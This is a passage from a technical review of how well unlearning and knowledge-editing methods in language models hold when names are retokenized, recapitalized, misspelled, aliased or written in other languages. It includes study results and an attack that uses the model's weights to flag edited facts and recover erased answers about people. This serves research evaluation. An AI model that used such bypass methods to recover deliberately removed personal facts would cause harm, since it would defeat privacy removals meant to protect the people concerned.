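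The facts came from six datasets. The most relevant here is the part of TOFU about real authors, normally used to check that unlearning the invented authors hasn't damaged knowledge of real ones. Baser and colleagues turned each question into a sentence to complete, such as "The novel 1984 was written by", and kept it only if the original model completed it correctly with the normal tokenization. They generated 30 random alternative tokenizations of each sentence and, after changing the fact, counted how many still produced the old answer. The models used greedy decoding, so the counts did not depend on random sampling of the output.

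Five of the six methods edit knowledge. They are MEMIT, three methods that try to limit the side effects of such edits (RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit), and CoME, which removes the outdated fact as it inserts the new one. The sixth, Locate-then-Unlearn (LTU), finds the neurons tied to a task and unlearns them. It was designed to help a model learn several tasks in turn without interference, rather than to erase a fact about someone.

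The bypass rate ranged from 19.7% to 58.9%, depending on the model, method and dataset. For real authors, it averaged 43% across all the models and methods. The 58.9% rate was also for real authors, with LTU on the newer Tulu model.

Baser and colleagues left out methods based on fine-tuning, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. In a side experiment, plain fine-tuning and repeated rounds of MEMIT both left fewer bypasses but changed more neighbouring facts. Gradient ascent and NPO may do better than MEMIT here. Zheng and colleagues found that models answer in normal tokens even when the question is split into unusual ones. If unlearning has made the usual tokens of an answer less likely, splitting the question differently may not undo that.

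### How much of the earlier recall survived

The bypass rate is a share of all alternative tokenizations, including those that didn't produce the right answer even before the edit. Baser and colleagues found that 70.1% of the alternative tokenizations produced the right answer for Llama 3 on real authors before any edit. They used the same sentences and splits for every method, so this baseline applies to all six. The table shows what the alternative tokenizations produced after the edits, and the last column divides the share of old answers by 70.1%.

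| Method | Old answer | New answer | Neither | Share of earlier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 43.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% | 62% |
| RECT | 46.4% | 26.5% | 27.1% | 66% |
| PRUNE | 42.6% | 31.1% | 26.3% | 61% |
| AlphaEdit | 42.6% | 30.0% | 27.4% | 61% |
| CoME | 44.1% | 29.0% | 26.9% | 63% |
| LTU | 57.1% | 1.0% | 41.9% | 81% |

With the editing methods, more than 60% of the earlier recall survived. The true figure may be slightly lower, since a few splits could have started to give the old answer only after the edit, but it is clearly far above zero. MEMIT's raw rate of 43.8% makes it look more effective than it was, because an edit that did nothing would have scored only 70.1%.

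Some of these edits may have failed even with normal tokens. For a later test, Baser and colleagues kept only the facts for which the new answer had become more probable than the old one, but they describe no such check for the bypass rates. If an edit had failed, the model would still give the old answer under most splits, and this would count as a bypass even though the split didn't cause it. This is especially a concern for LTU, whose replacement answer appeared in only 1% of cases.

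A low bypass rate can also mislead when a model often gives neither the old answer nor the new one. After MEMIT, OLMo 2 gave the old answer for 38.5% of the alternative tokenizations of real-author sentences, compared with 43.8% for Llama 3, but it gave the new answer for only 11.4% and neither answer for half of them. The smaller OLMo 2 model that Zheng and colleagues tested also handled unusual splits poorly, so many of the failures to give either answer probably have little to do with the edit. Among the splits that produced one of the two answers, the edit was less effective in OLMo 2, which gave the old answer 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama 3.

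The 70.1% baseline is lower than the results of Zheng and colleagues would suggest. In their tests, Llama 3.1's score on TOFU questions went from 82.1 to 83.8 when the text was split randomly. Part of the difference may come from the format. Zheng and colleagues retrained a small Llama model in several ways and found that how well it handled odd tokens depended on having the question and the answer in separate turns of a conversation. When a model continues an oddly split sentence, its answer is part of the same text as the odd tokens. Asking the same questions in a chat format might therefore bring out more facts, both before and after an edit.

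### Splitting the sentence or splitting the name

Baser and colleagues print one example in full, for a Llama 3 model in which AlphaEdit had changed the author of *1984* from George Orwell to George R.R. Martin. With normal tokens, the model output Martin. Splitting "The novel" into "T·h·e· ·n·ove·l" brought back Orwell, while splitting it into "Th·e· ·nov·el" produced Michael Moorcock, who was neither the original nor the edited answer.

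The title has the same two tokens, "198" and "4", in all three versions, so a different split of the title can't have brought Orwell back. The sentence also contains no person's name, since the name is the answer. The cause must be the words around the title, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that the key for a subject changes when other text comes before it, even if the subject stays the same.

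For real authors in Llama 3, the splits were also severe, usually changing about three quarters of the tokens. The edit distance between the normal and alternative token sequences (where 0 means identical) averaged 0.74 for splits that gave the right answer before the edit and 0.81 for those that didn't.

If only the name changed and the rest of the question stayed intact, leaks could be more or less common than the published rates. The model should find more of its facts, which would leave more to leak. When Kaplan and colleagues split only the names of countries, a model still got most of the capitals right. But the vector for the name should also stay closer to the normal one, so more of the edit should reach it. The published rates don't show which effect is larger.

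Testing this would take little compute. "Mennea" has six letters, so a tokenizer could cut it in five places, giving at most 2⁵ = 32 splits. The full "Pietro Mennea", with its space, has at most 2¹² = 4,096. The real numbers are smaller because every piece must be in the vocabulary. A tester could try every split of a surname while tokenizing the other words as usual, then tokenize the name as usual and split the other words. Comparing the two results would show how much of the leakage comes from splitting the name.

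A whole prompt has far too many possible splits to test them all, so they have to be sampled, and the sampling method affects the result. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gives every possible tokenization an equal chance of being drawn. It builds each one token by token, weighting each possible next token by the number of ways to complete the rest. Zheng and colleagues sample only splits finer than the normal one. Equal chances favour small pieces. If all 32 splits of "Mennea" were possible, the average one would have 3.5 pieces, and only one would keep the name whole. Accuracy falls as the pieces get smaller, so bypass rates from different sampling methods aren't directly comparable. Tolerance of odd splits also differs between languages, so a baseline from English prompts won't work for other languages.

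### Which splits still find the fact

Why do some alternative tokenizations work while others fail? Baser and colleagues looked for a signal inside the models before any edit. They took the vector at the last token of the subject, about a third of the way up the layers, and compared it with the vector from the normal tokenization:

S = cos(h_alternative, h_normal)

S was better than the edit distance between the token sequences at separating the splits that give the right answer from those that don't. The AUC for S, the same kind of score as the AUROC above, is the chance that a randomly chosen working split has a higher S than a randomly chosen failing one. For real authors, it was between 0.80 and 0.85 in the five models, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for edit distance. Across all the datasets, the lowest AUC for S (0.684) was above the highest for edit distance (0.674).

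In Llama 3, S averaged 0.67 for the splits that worked on real authors and 0.44 for those that failed. Whether the model still forms a similar vector seems to matter more than how many tokens have changed, which fits the account of detokenization in early layers. But this is only a correlation, and odd tokens elsewhere in the sentence could both lower S and make the question harder to understand.

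After MEMIT edits on real authors, Baser and colleagues report that splits giving the old answer clustered at high similarity to the normal tokens' vector, while those giving the new answer were concentrated at lower similarity. This is puzzling, because a split that leads to nearly the same vector as the normal tokens should receive most of the edit and so tend to give the new answer. One possible reason is that the charts pool many facts. If the edit failed for some facts whose vectors hardly move under any split, those facts would add many old answers at high similarity.

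Until someone compares splits of the same fact, this is weak evidence either way about how similarity affects whether an edit transfers from one split to another. The predictor is more useful for choosing which splits to try on an original model than for predicting which ones will leak.

### Finding facts that someone has altered

The same weakness lets an outsider search for altered facts without the original model. Baser and colleagues built an attack that does this by choosing splits according to their similarity to the normal one. It tests a fact with 20 splits of moderate similarity (0.3 to 0.5) and flags it as changed if fewer than a tenth of them produce the model's normal answer. The idea is that a fact from the original training usually survives at least some odd splits, while an edited answer often doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with new answers appearing mostly at low similarity,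 unless a minority of facts accounts for most of them.

If the attack flags a fact, it tries 50 splits that are closer to the normal one (0.7 and above), discards those that repeat the normal answer, and takes the most common answer among the rest. Across all models, methods and datasets, this recovered the old answer 60.9% of the time, and the old answer was among the five most common 74.5% of the time.

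Choosing splits at random recovered the old answer as the first guess in only 30.7% of cases, but most of that gap seems to come from the first step, flagging altered facts. For one set of general facts in Llama 3, random splits flagged 40.9% of the altered facts, and the old answer was among the top five guesses for 39.8% of all the altered facts. The attack only guesses at facts it has flagged, so for those facts the random version nearly always had the old answer in its top five. Someone who already suspects that a developer has removed a particular fact may not need to choose splits carefully.

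Searching a model for unknown edits is much harder than the test scores suggest. Half of the test cases were altered. For real authors in Llama 3.1, the attack caught 83.9% of the altered facts and wrongly flagged 15.0% of the unaltered ones. If an auditor checked 10,000 facts and a developer had altered 100 of them, the attack would, at the same rates, flag about 84 altered facts and 1,485 unaltered ones, so only about one flag in nineteen would be right.

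Either way, the attacker needs the model's weights to choose the tokens and to read the internal vectors, so this is mainly a problem for developers who release the weights after unlearning.

### A change of capitals

Changing a capital letter in a name is easy and may also change the tokens. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters unlearn the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986. The forget questions all named "Challenger", and the word appeared nowhere in the retain set. They then asked the model ten harmless questions that used the word in other senses, such as which carmaker sells a model called Challenger. They asked each question twice, once with "Challenger" and once with "challenger".

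After RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten questions when the name had the capital letter. With the lowercase letter, it gave plausible answers to all ten, though many were wrong. It correctly answered "Dodge" to the question about the car, which the original model had answered with "Chrysler".

Unlearning did not necessarily cause the wrong answers, because the original model also changed some of its answers when the capitalization changed. Asked which British ship gave Challenger Deep its name, it correctly answered "HMS Challenger", but when the question spelled the name "challenger Deep", it answered "Trieste", a different vessel.

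Other methods reacted less sharply to the capital:

- JensUn, a method from Singh and colleagues that trains the model towards "No idea", put a stray "No" into its answers to six questions with the capital and two without. With only ten questions, a gap of that size could easily be chance.
- GradDiff gave badly degraded answers in both versions, so the small letter offered no escape.
- NPO rarely produced gibberish, but twice brought up the disaster when the question was about something else.
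- PDU, which treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints, and JensUn++, the team's own method, answered fluently in both versions.

Peleg and colleagues conclude that RMU had learned a filter for the exact tokens of "Challenger". This looks like an unusually narrow version of the accidental trigger that Dang and colleagues describe. It is surprising because RMU usually acts late enough in the model that capitalization should matter little.

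But the capital also changes the meaning, since "Challenger" is a name and "challenger" is an ordinary word for someone who competes for a title. The model might therefore give them different vectors even if it split them the same way, and Peleg and colleagues don't report the tokens. A fairer comparison would keep the capital and change only the split, or use a name such as "Buffett" that has no everyday meaning in lower case.

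Another result from the same RMU model supports the idea that the word itself triggers the apparent forgetting. When the questions named Challenger, the model's answers revealed only 4% of the 25 facts it was supposed to forget. When Peleg and colleagues added questions that left out the name and referred to the disaster of January 1986, the answers revealed 80%, not far below the original model's 92%. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model, and leaving out the name was enough to recover it. For JensUn, the figure was 0% both with and without the extra questions.

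The ten harmless questions test over-forgetting, so they can't show whether writing "challenger disaster" in lower case would also bring the facts back. If RMU learned a filter for one capitalised word, the lower-case spelling should bring them back. For people, the risk would then be greatest with surnames that are also common words, such as "King", because the lower-case form leads the model to something other than the person. The filter might still catch a question about "stephen king", because the first name points to the novelist.

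## Does forgetting hold for misspellings, nicknames, full names and other scripts?

Typos are the variant that users produce most easily, but no published unlearning test appears to misspell people's names and check which facts the model still outputs. There is some evidence on aliases, mainly from two studies, and more on other languages. However, the studies of other languages nearly always change the language of the whole question, not just the script of the name.

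### Misspellings

A few studies come close to testing whether forgetting holds for misspelled names. In one version of their method, Wang and colleagues misspelled names by deleting, changing or adding letters, but they did this while training the model to forget. Baser and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the letters, and Peleg and colleagues changed only the capitalization of one letter.

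Whether forgetting holds for a misspelling probably depends on where in the model the intended name is recognized. Suppose a method such as RMU has changed layers 5 to 7. If the model has turned "Waren Buffett" into roughly its usual vector for Warren Buffett by layer 5, the forgetting should apply. If the model recognizes the name only in later layers, the name passes through the changed layers in an unfamiliar form. The model might then still produce the facts, unless it has already passed the layers that look them up. Late recognition is plausible, since Tsuji and colleagues found neurons that respond to typos in the middle layers of every model they tested.

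Testing misspellings on a small model would take little compute. "Buffett" has 385 single-slip misspellings: 5 drop a letter, 4 swap two neighbouring letters, 175 replace a letter and 201 add one. Asking 100 questions with each would take 38,500 short prompts. One of the misspellings, "Buffet", is an ordinary word, so a tester should report it separately. RedirectQA would supply misspellings that people actually make, and Nishida and colleagues have already measured how well 13 models handle them before unlearning.

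### Replacing the subject's name with an alias

Wang and colleagues compare the most unlearning methods on alternative names. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions from ZsRE, a dataset often used to test knowledge editing, and then made it unlearn some of the answers. Not all of the dataset's subjects are people. They then replaced the subject of 73 forgotten questions with an alias or synonym. For example, they changed "Who is the son of Prince Charles" to "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George".

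They tried thirteen existing methods and their own, PerMU, and the table shows a selection. The first score column gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the right ones, and the second gives the probability of the right answer, both out of 100.

| Method | Overlap with the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 50.4 | 17.0 |
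| Instruction in the prompt | 64.8 | 48.8 |
| Task vectors | 85.9 | 79.6 |
| PerMU | 88.2 | 79.6 |
| NPO | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 92.4 | 83.3 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 96.5 | 84.9 |

The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. All the existing methods except the prompt instruction left an overlap between 85.9 and 97.2.

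Forgetting may have almost never reached an alias because the methods forgot very little in the first place. The results don't include scores for the same 73 questions under their original names, so we can't check this directly. It is quite likely, though, because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all the methods would preserve the model's general abilities to a similar degree, which limits how much each method can change the model. They do give both scores for questions about the Harry Potter books. After gradient ascent, Llama 2 scored 93.5 on the original questions and 93.1 on reworded ones, so there was hardly any forgetting that could carry over to the new wording.

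What we need is a comparison of two losses:

carry-over = (share of the score lost under the variant) / (share of the score lost under the canonical name)

The published numbers are compatible with both good and poor carry-over from the original names to the aliases. If gradient ascent lowered the score from 100 to 90 under the original names and from 100 to 92 under the aliases, carry-over would be 8/10, or 0.8. If the score under the original names fell to 55 instead, the same alias result would give a carry-over of 8/45, or about 0.18.

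The control model, which never saw the forget set, has the same scores on the alias test as on a separate test with reversed questions ("Who is the father of Prince William?"). The alias test has 73 questions and the reversed test has 96, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake, and the 50.4 may not belong to the alias test. It is also unclear whether the initial training included the questions with aliases. If it did, the model may have memorised each answer twice, once under each name, and unlearning one copy could easily leave the other intact.

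The method that did best leaves the weights unchanged and adds an instruction telling the model to answer as if it had never known about the subject. If the instruction gives the usual name and the question gives an alias, the model has to match the two before it can comply. Bronec and Helcl (2026) similarly argue in *Thesis Proposal* that a model can refuse to discuss a particular person only if it still has knowledge of that person. Good coverage of aliases can therefore be a sign that the model retains this knowledge. The instruction also lowered the model's score on material it should have kept to 57.1, compared with about 68 after gradient ascent or NPO, so part of its success may come from making answers worse in general. Anyone who controls the prompt can also remove the instruction.

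Editing studies do report results under the original names, and these results look more favourable. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, most of MEMIT's edits also held when the subject was reworded.

### How ERUF suppresses a person

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tests nicknames more directly. Its method, ERUF, is meant to weaken the model's internal representation of a person, and in the paper's results the forgetting mostly extends to aliases.

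ERUF starts by looking for a direction in the model's internal vectors that stands for the person. Mahmood and colleagues collected facts about eleven musical acts, including Taylor Swift, Eminem and the band Queen, and turned them into 5,824 prompts. They ran these through the model, recorded the activity of its MLPs and averaged it over the tokens of each prompt. After putting the numbers on a common scale, they calculated

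d = mean(S_pos) − mean(S_neg)

where S_pos holds the activity for prompts about the target and S_neg mostly the activity for prompts about the other acts. The use of other musicians for comparison matters, because it should keep d from simply meaning "pop music". In Llama 3.1, the targets were easiest to tell apart in the middle to late layers.

The next step is a small add-on called a capsule. It splits a vector into a part that points along d and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first. How much it does so depends on a gate:

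g = σ(k(z − τ))

Here z measures how strongly the vector points along d, in standard deviations, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Mahmood and colleagues set τ to 3 and k to 1.6, so the gate is 4% open at z = 1, half open at z = 3 and 96% open at z = 5. A nickname that only weakly activates the person's direction would therefore escape most of the suppression.

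Whenever the capsule's gate opens, ERUF stores the suppressed answer with the original one. It then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to prefer the suppressed answer so that the capsule can be removed. The training also penalises the original answer and up to 12 tokens from the person's name, and it discourages changes on harmless prompts. The templates that Mahmood and colleagues print have one slot for the person and none for a nickname, so the aliases seem to be new to the unlearned model when the test begins.

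### ERUF's results on aliases

In the alias test, a nickname, stage name, shortened name or similar identifier replaces the standard name. One example asks for music-trivia clues about "T. Swift". Mahmood and colleagues count the person as recovered if the response meets any of three conditions:

- It contains the person's name or a known alias.
- It contains at least 15% of a list of keywords about the person.
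- The model gives tokens associated with the person a probability of at least 0.02 over eight steps of its output.

None of these requires a correct fact, so a response such as "I don't know who T. Swift is" could count as recovery if "T. Swift" is on the list of aliases.

The table compares the alias prompts with direct requests for a profile of the person, which presumably use the standard name. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B. OPT-OUT, Choi and colleagues' method, aims to remove everything a model knows about a person. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and ReGLU and LUNAR work on the model's internal vectors.

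| Method | Recovered, direct | Recovered, alias | Person named, direct | Person named, alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.14% | 88.89% | 61.43% | 57.78% |
| OPT-OUT | 72.73% | 73.94% | 54.55% | 37.58% |
| SimNPO | 84.85% | 87.88% | 65.15% | 55.76% |
| ReGLU | 54.55% | 93.94% | 16.67% | 36.97% |
| LUNAR | 78.79% | 69.70% | 56.06% | 38.18% |
| ERUF | 12.86% | 22.47% | 1.43% | 7.87% |

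We can learn little about whether forgetting carries over to aliases from the poor alias results of OPT-OUT, SimNPO and LUNAR, because these methods barely worked on the direct prompts. OPT-OUT and LUNAR even reduced mentions of the person more on the alias prompts than on the direct ones. I would expect odd results like this when there is so little forgetting to begin with.

ReGLU and ERUF are more informative. ReGLU cut the share of responses that name the person by 73% on direct prompts but only 36% on alias prompts, a carry-over of about 0.5. ERUF cut it by 98% and 86%, a carry-over of 0.88, or 0.90 using the recovery score. In a second set of prompts, ERUF reduced mentions of the person from 82% of responses to none on direct requests, and from 79% to 16% on prompts with aliases, a carry-over of 0.80. By this measure, most of ERUF's forgetting extends to aliases, although the model still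 mentions the person more often when prompted with an alias than with the standard name.

### Why ReGLU scores above the original model

ReGLU's recovery score on aliases is 93.94%, higher than the 88.89% before unlearning. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about these musicians, and the other columns suggest a more ordinary explanation.

After unlearning with ReGLU, the model named the person less often, but 57% of its responses counted as recovered without naming the person, compared with 31% before unlearning. The increase therefore comes entirely from the keywords and the token probabilities. If the keywords include general terms such as "singer" or "Grammy", a wrong answer about another musician could contain enough of them to count. ReGLU also damaged the model, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on harmless text by 51%. A damaged model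 might well spread small amounts of probability over tokens it would normally avoid, which could be enough to pass the low threshold of 0.02.

Chance could also explain the increase of five percentage points, since the samples are small and the prompts concern only eleven acts. The models also don't seem to have answered quite the same set of alias prompts, as the original model's percentages are consistent with a total of 180 prompts and those of the four comparison methods with 165. The gap between ERUF and the original model is far too large to be due to chance.

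### How much ERUF's success says about nicknames

The measure probably makes ERUF look more effective than it is, because ERUF's training penalises the tokens of the person's name and the test partly counts those same tokens. When Mahmood and colleagues removed that penalty, the probability of tokens associated with the person rose from 0.066 times its level before unlearning to 1.275 times that level.

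A model can stop naming someone and still retain many facts about them. For four of the musicians, Mahmood and colleagues also scored the model's answers to RWKU questions for factual accuracy. The average fell from 0.742 to 0.362 on direct questions, but only from 0.788 to 0.601 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Much of the factual knowledge evidently survived ERUF, and nobody has measured how much of it prompting with an alias would recover.

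The results group easy aliases such as "T. Swift", which keeps the whole surname, with stage names that look nothing like the standard name. The categories also overlap. One prompt in a separate test on clues about a person's connections describes a Detroit rapper associated with "Slim Shady", which is itself another name for Eminem.

Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that ERUF can suppress musicians the model should remember. Some of the low recovery on aliases may therefore occur because the model says less about pop stars in general. Testing aliases of musicians outside the forget set would show whether this is the case.

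### Another script or another language?

A Russian question about Warren Buffett usually differs from the English one in two ways: the language of the question and the script of his name. A test that changes both can't tell which of them matters. There are four possible combinations:

| Language of the question | Name | Existing unlearning tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | Warren Buffett | The usual benchmarks |
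| English | Уоррен Баффетт | None known |
| Russian | Warren Buffett | None known |
| Russian | Уоррен Баффетт | Translated benchmarks, where the translation also converts names |

The second row would isolate the effect of the script. Liu and colleagues made the reverse change before unlearning by putting English names into questions in other languages, but no one seems to have tried either change on an unlearned model.

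In translated benchmarks, forgetting in one language often fails to carry over to others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate TOFU's invented authors from English into nine other languages. They trained Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on all ten versions, then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time.

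Before unlearning, the model gave the right answers to the English questions a probability of 0.98. NPO in English lowered this to 0.25, but NPO in French lowered it only to 0.71 and in Hindi to 0.94. French unlearning therefore had 37% of the effect of English unlearning on these questions, and Hindi unlearning had about 5%.

Forgetting can fail even when the script stays the same. Most of it was lost in French, which shares an alphabet with English and where a translator would normally leave an author's name as it is. Even more was lost in Hindi. The different script may be part of the reason, but Hindi also differs from English in vocabulary and grammar. Farashah and colleagues found that similarity in sentence structure best predicted whether forgetting would spread from one language to another. The pattern across languages was much the same for GradDiff, NPO and a variant of GradDiff.

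The design makes failure likely. The model learned every fact ten times, once in each language, and may have stored ten partly separate copies. The answers are also in different languages, so making an English answer less likely has no direct effect on the tokens of the Hindi one. A real person's details may appear mainly in one language, and a model that learned them there would have fewer copies to remove. The forget set has only two authors, so the exact numbers could also depend on which two were chosen.

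*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) has a design that could address the problem of separate copies. It translates TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and lets the languages used for unlearning differ from those used to teach the facts. If a model learned about an author only in English, any correct answer in Russian would have to draw on what it learned in English. A researcher could make the model unlearn the author in English and check whether the correct Russian answers also disappear. German and Turkish use Latin letters while Russian and Chinese don't, so comparing them gives some indication of the role of script, although the language of the question also changes.

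Results for other models are somewhat more encouraging. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 in languages including English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi. Forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken considerably across more distant languages and scripts. Unlearning in one language could also affect a second language more than unlearning in the second affected the first.

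That asymmetry is hard to explain by script alone, since the difference between Latin letters and Devanagari is the same in both directions. How well the model knows each language may play a part. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scored 0.62 in English and 0.41 in Hindi on the material it was supposed to keep. Weaker performance in Hindi could make unlearning in Hindi less effective and also make a forgotten fact harder to bring out with a Hindi question.

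*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies six methods to translated versions of TOFU, using the same three models among others. It describes a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and the original one, and treats a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. By that definition, a model that had forgotten nothing would pass. The intended comparison was probably with the model that never saw the forget set, as in TOFU.

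### Keeping the answer in English

Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, remove one of the complications. They ask TOFU questions in a second language but request the answer in English, so the tokens of the answer stay the same. They compare the results with those for reworded questions, on a scale where a higher score means better forgetting:

| Method | Reworded question | Second language |
|---|---|---|
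| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| OFMU, their own method | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Forgetting was weaker in the second language for every method, but not dramatically. This fits the idea that part of the failure in translated benchmarks comes from the change in the answer. It is only weak evidence, because the scores aren't comparable with the probabilities that Farashah and colleagues report, and each score averages just three runs. In describing this test, Asif and Amiri don't specify the second language or how they wrote the authors' names.

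The multilingual prompts in the ERUF study give an indirect clue about a musician and ask for the answer in another language. Recovery fell from 84% to 33% on these prompts, a smaller reduction than on direct requests. Because the prompts leave out the name, they don't test whether forgetting holds when it is written in another script.

A multilingual benchmark may not test whether forgetting carries over between languages. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 invented actors and film directors, with 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each person appears in only one language, so the benchmark can't show whether a fact forgotten in one language reappears in another. All five languages use Latin letters, and every question contains the person's full name. *FAME* is instead useful for checking whether unlearning works in languages other than English.

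Bronec and Helcl describe research on unlearning across languages as fragmented, with nearly every study using different datasets and measures. They plan a common benchmark that starts with languages including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, while Greek has its own alphabet, so the comparison should show how much similarity between languages helps. It can't isolate the effect of script, though, because Greek also differs from the others in other ways.

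Serbian would make a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A tester could ask an unlearned model the same Serbian question in each script, then change only the script of the name. For English questions, the tester could use the 601 pairs of names that Gopal and colleagues collected. The tester would make a model unlearn some of those people under their Latin names, then ask the same English questions with the names in Devanagari, keeping only the questions that the original model could answer.

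## What makes forgetting cover more spellings, and what does it cost?

ERUF covered most aliases without training on them, but other methods may need the variants in the forget set. To make a model unlearn Pelé, a developer could include examples that use "Pelé", "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" and a few common misspellings. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for people's names. The closest experiment does this with alternative tokenizations and also measures the damage to other facts.

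### Unlearning one variant after another

Baser and colleagues used MEMIT to change a fact in Llama 3 with the normal tokenization. Then they searched for an alternative tokenization that still produced the old answer, and applied MEMIT again to that tokenization. They stopped when the search found nothing or after four rounds, counting the first edit. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on each fact for up to 25 steps, using only the normal tokenization.

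To measure side effects, they paired each of 1,000 facts with a neighbouring fact whose internal vector is very similar (cosine similarity above 0.9), then checked how far each method shifted the log-probability of the neighbour's original answer. The last column compares this shift with that of a single MEMIT edit.

| Method | Bypass rate | Side effect on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one round | 32% | 1.0 |
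| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning, normal tokens only | 8% | 5.2 |

The second round has the best trade-off between reducing bypasses and adding side effects. It reduces the bypass rate by 18 percentage points. The third reduces it by five more points and adds more side effects than the second did, about five times as many per point.

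The second round adds only one tokenization per fact, but it also helped with tokenizations it was not trained on. The main experiments tested 30 per fact, so an extra edit that worked only for the one it was trained on would have lowered the bypass rate by about three points at most. If names behave the same way, a developer might not need to list every misspelling.

But a second edit also strengthens the change, whatever tokens it uses, and a stronger edit should reach more variants. A comparison with a model edited twice using the normal tokens is missing. If that model's rate also fell to 14%, the variety of tokens would have made no difference.

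Fine-tuning changes more neighbouring facts than a single MEMIT edit, which is why Baser and colleagues consider it less suitable for targeted unlearning. But it leaves slightly fewer bypasses and does less damage than three rounds of MEMIT, even without training on alternative tokenizations. This fits the prediction that training all the layers reaches more variants than editing a few.

These results come from one model, and the team chose closely related facts so that side effects would be likely. The side effects are also measured in relative terms, so 8.6 times a tiny shift might still be harmless. Some could even be welcome, because a developer who wants to remove everything about a person would also want to remove neighbouring facts about that person.

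### Disturbing the name during training

PerMU, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, uses a disturbed version of the name to work out how the model would answer if it didn't know the person. For each question in the forget set, it does the following:

1. It finds the tokens of the name and adds random noise to their input vectors, so that the model no longer recognises the person.
2. It runs the model on the normal question and on the noisy one, and records the probability of every possible next token in each case.
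3. It calculates a target for each token: p_target = p_noisy − C · p_normal, where C is usually 0.1.
4. It trains the model towards these targets, with ordinary training on the retain set alongside.

Suppose a model completes "Pietro Mennea is a citizen of" with "Italy" 90% of the time, and noise lowers this to 20%. The target for "Italy" is then 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.11. If "France" rises from 1% to 10% under noise, its target is 0.099, so the subtraction hardly affects it. If noise had lowered "Italy" to 5%, its target would be negative (−0.04), and the training formula would then lower the probability of "Italy" much as gradient ascent does.

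The team chose to disturb the name because models are especially sensitive to it. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the team's measure of sensitivity was roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as high for the subject's tokens as for other tokens.

PerMU made Llama 2 forget much more about ten of TOFU's invented authors than the older methods did. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers, out of 100.

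| Method | Forgotten authors | Forgotten authors, reworded questions | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the ten authors | 39.6 | 35.8 | 91.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2 | 46.0 | 95.0 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 47.3 | 95.7 |
| PerMU | 33.7 | 29.0 | 83.6 |

In the last column, PerMU scores about 12 points lower than gradient ascent and NPO. A larger C would lower the score further. In the smaller model, raising C from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the overlap for forgotten authors from 46 to 13, but also reduced the overall utility score from 50 to 32.

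As described in its paper, PerMU uses the noisy name only to create the target, then trains the model to produce that target when it reads the ordinary name. It does not train the model to forget under other spellings. That may be why PerMU did so well on reworded questions, which keep the name, but still left an overlap of 88 when an alias replaced the subject. The alias test used different data, though, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

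### Using misspellings as the disturbance

In the version of PerMU that misspells names, Wang and colleagues used the misspellings instead of noise. These are the results for Llama 2, again as overlap with the right answers:

| Authors to forget | Forgotten authors: noise | Forgotten authors: misspelling | Other authors: noise | Other authors: misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.4 | 19.3 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
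| 10 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 94.1 | 70.7 |

Misspellings produced more forgetting in all three cases, but the damage to other authors grew with the size of the forget set. With 20 authors to forget, using misspellings instead of noise lowered the score on the other authors by 23 points. The overall utility score fell by less than one point because it also covers real authors and general facts, where the damage was small. A developer who checked only that score would miss most of the damage to people similar to the targets. Wang and colleagues prefer noise for this reason.

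The test questions used the authors' normal names, so the results don't show whether the model also forgot the authors under misspelled names. It may not have, because the method works only if the misspelling stops the model from recognising the person. If the model still recognises "Waren Buffett", the two runs give nearly the same probabilities, and the target is about 0.9 times the normal probability for every token. The answers then keep their order, and the model has almost nothing to learn. The method would therefore be weakest on common misspellings of famous people's names, which are also the misspellings most likely to bring out facts.

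A simple fix might be to calculate the target with noise, then train the model to produce it for the canonical name, the misspellings and the nicknames. This would combine PerMU with the first remedy, and would probably bring some of that remedy's side effects.

### Varying the sentences around the name

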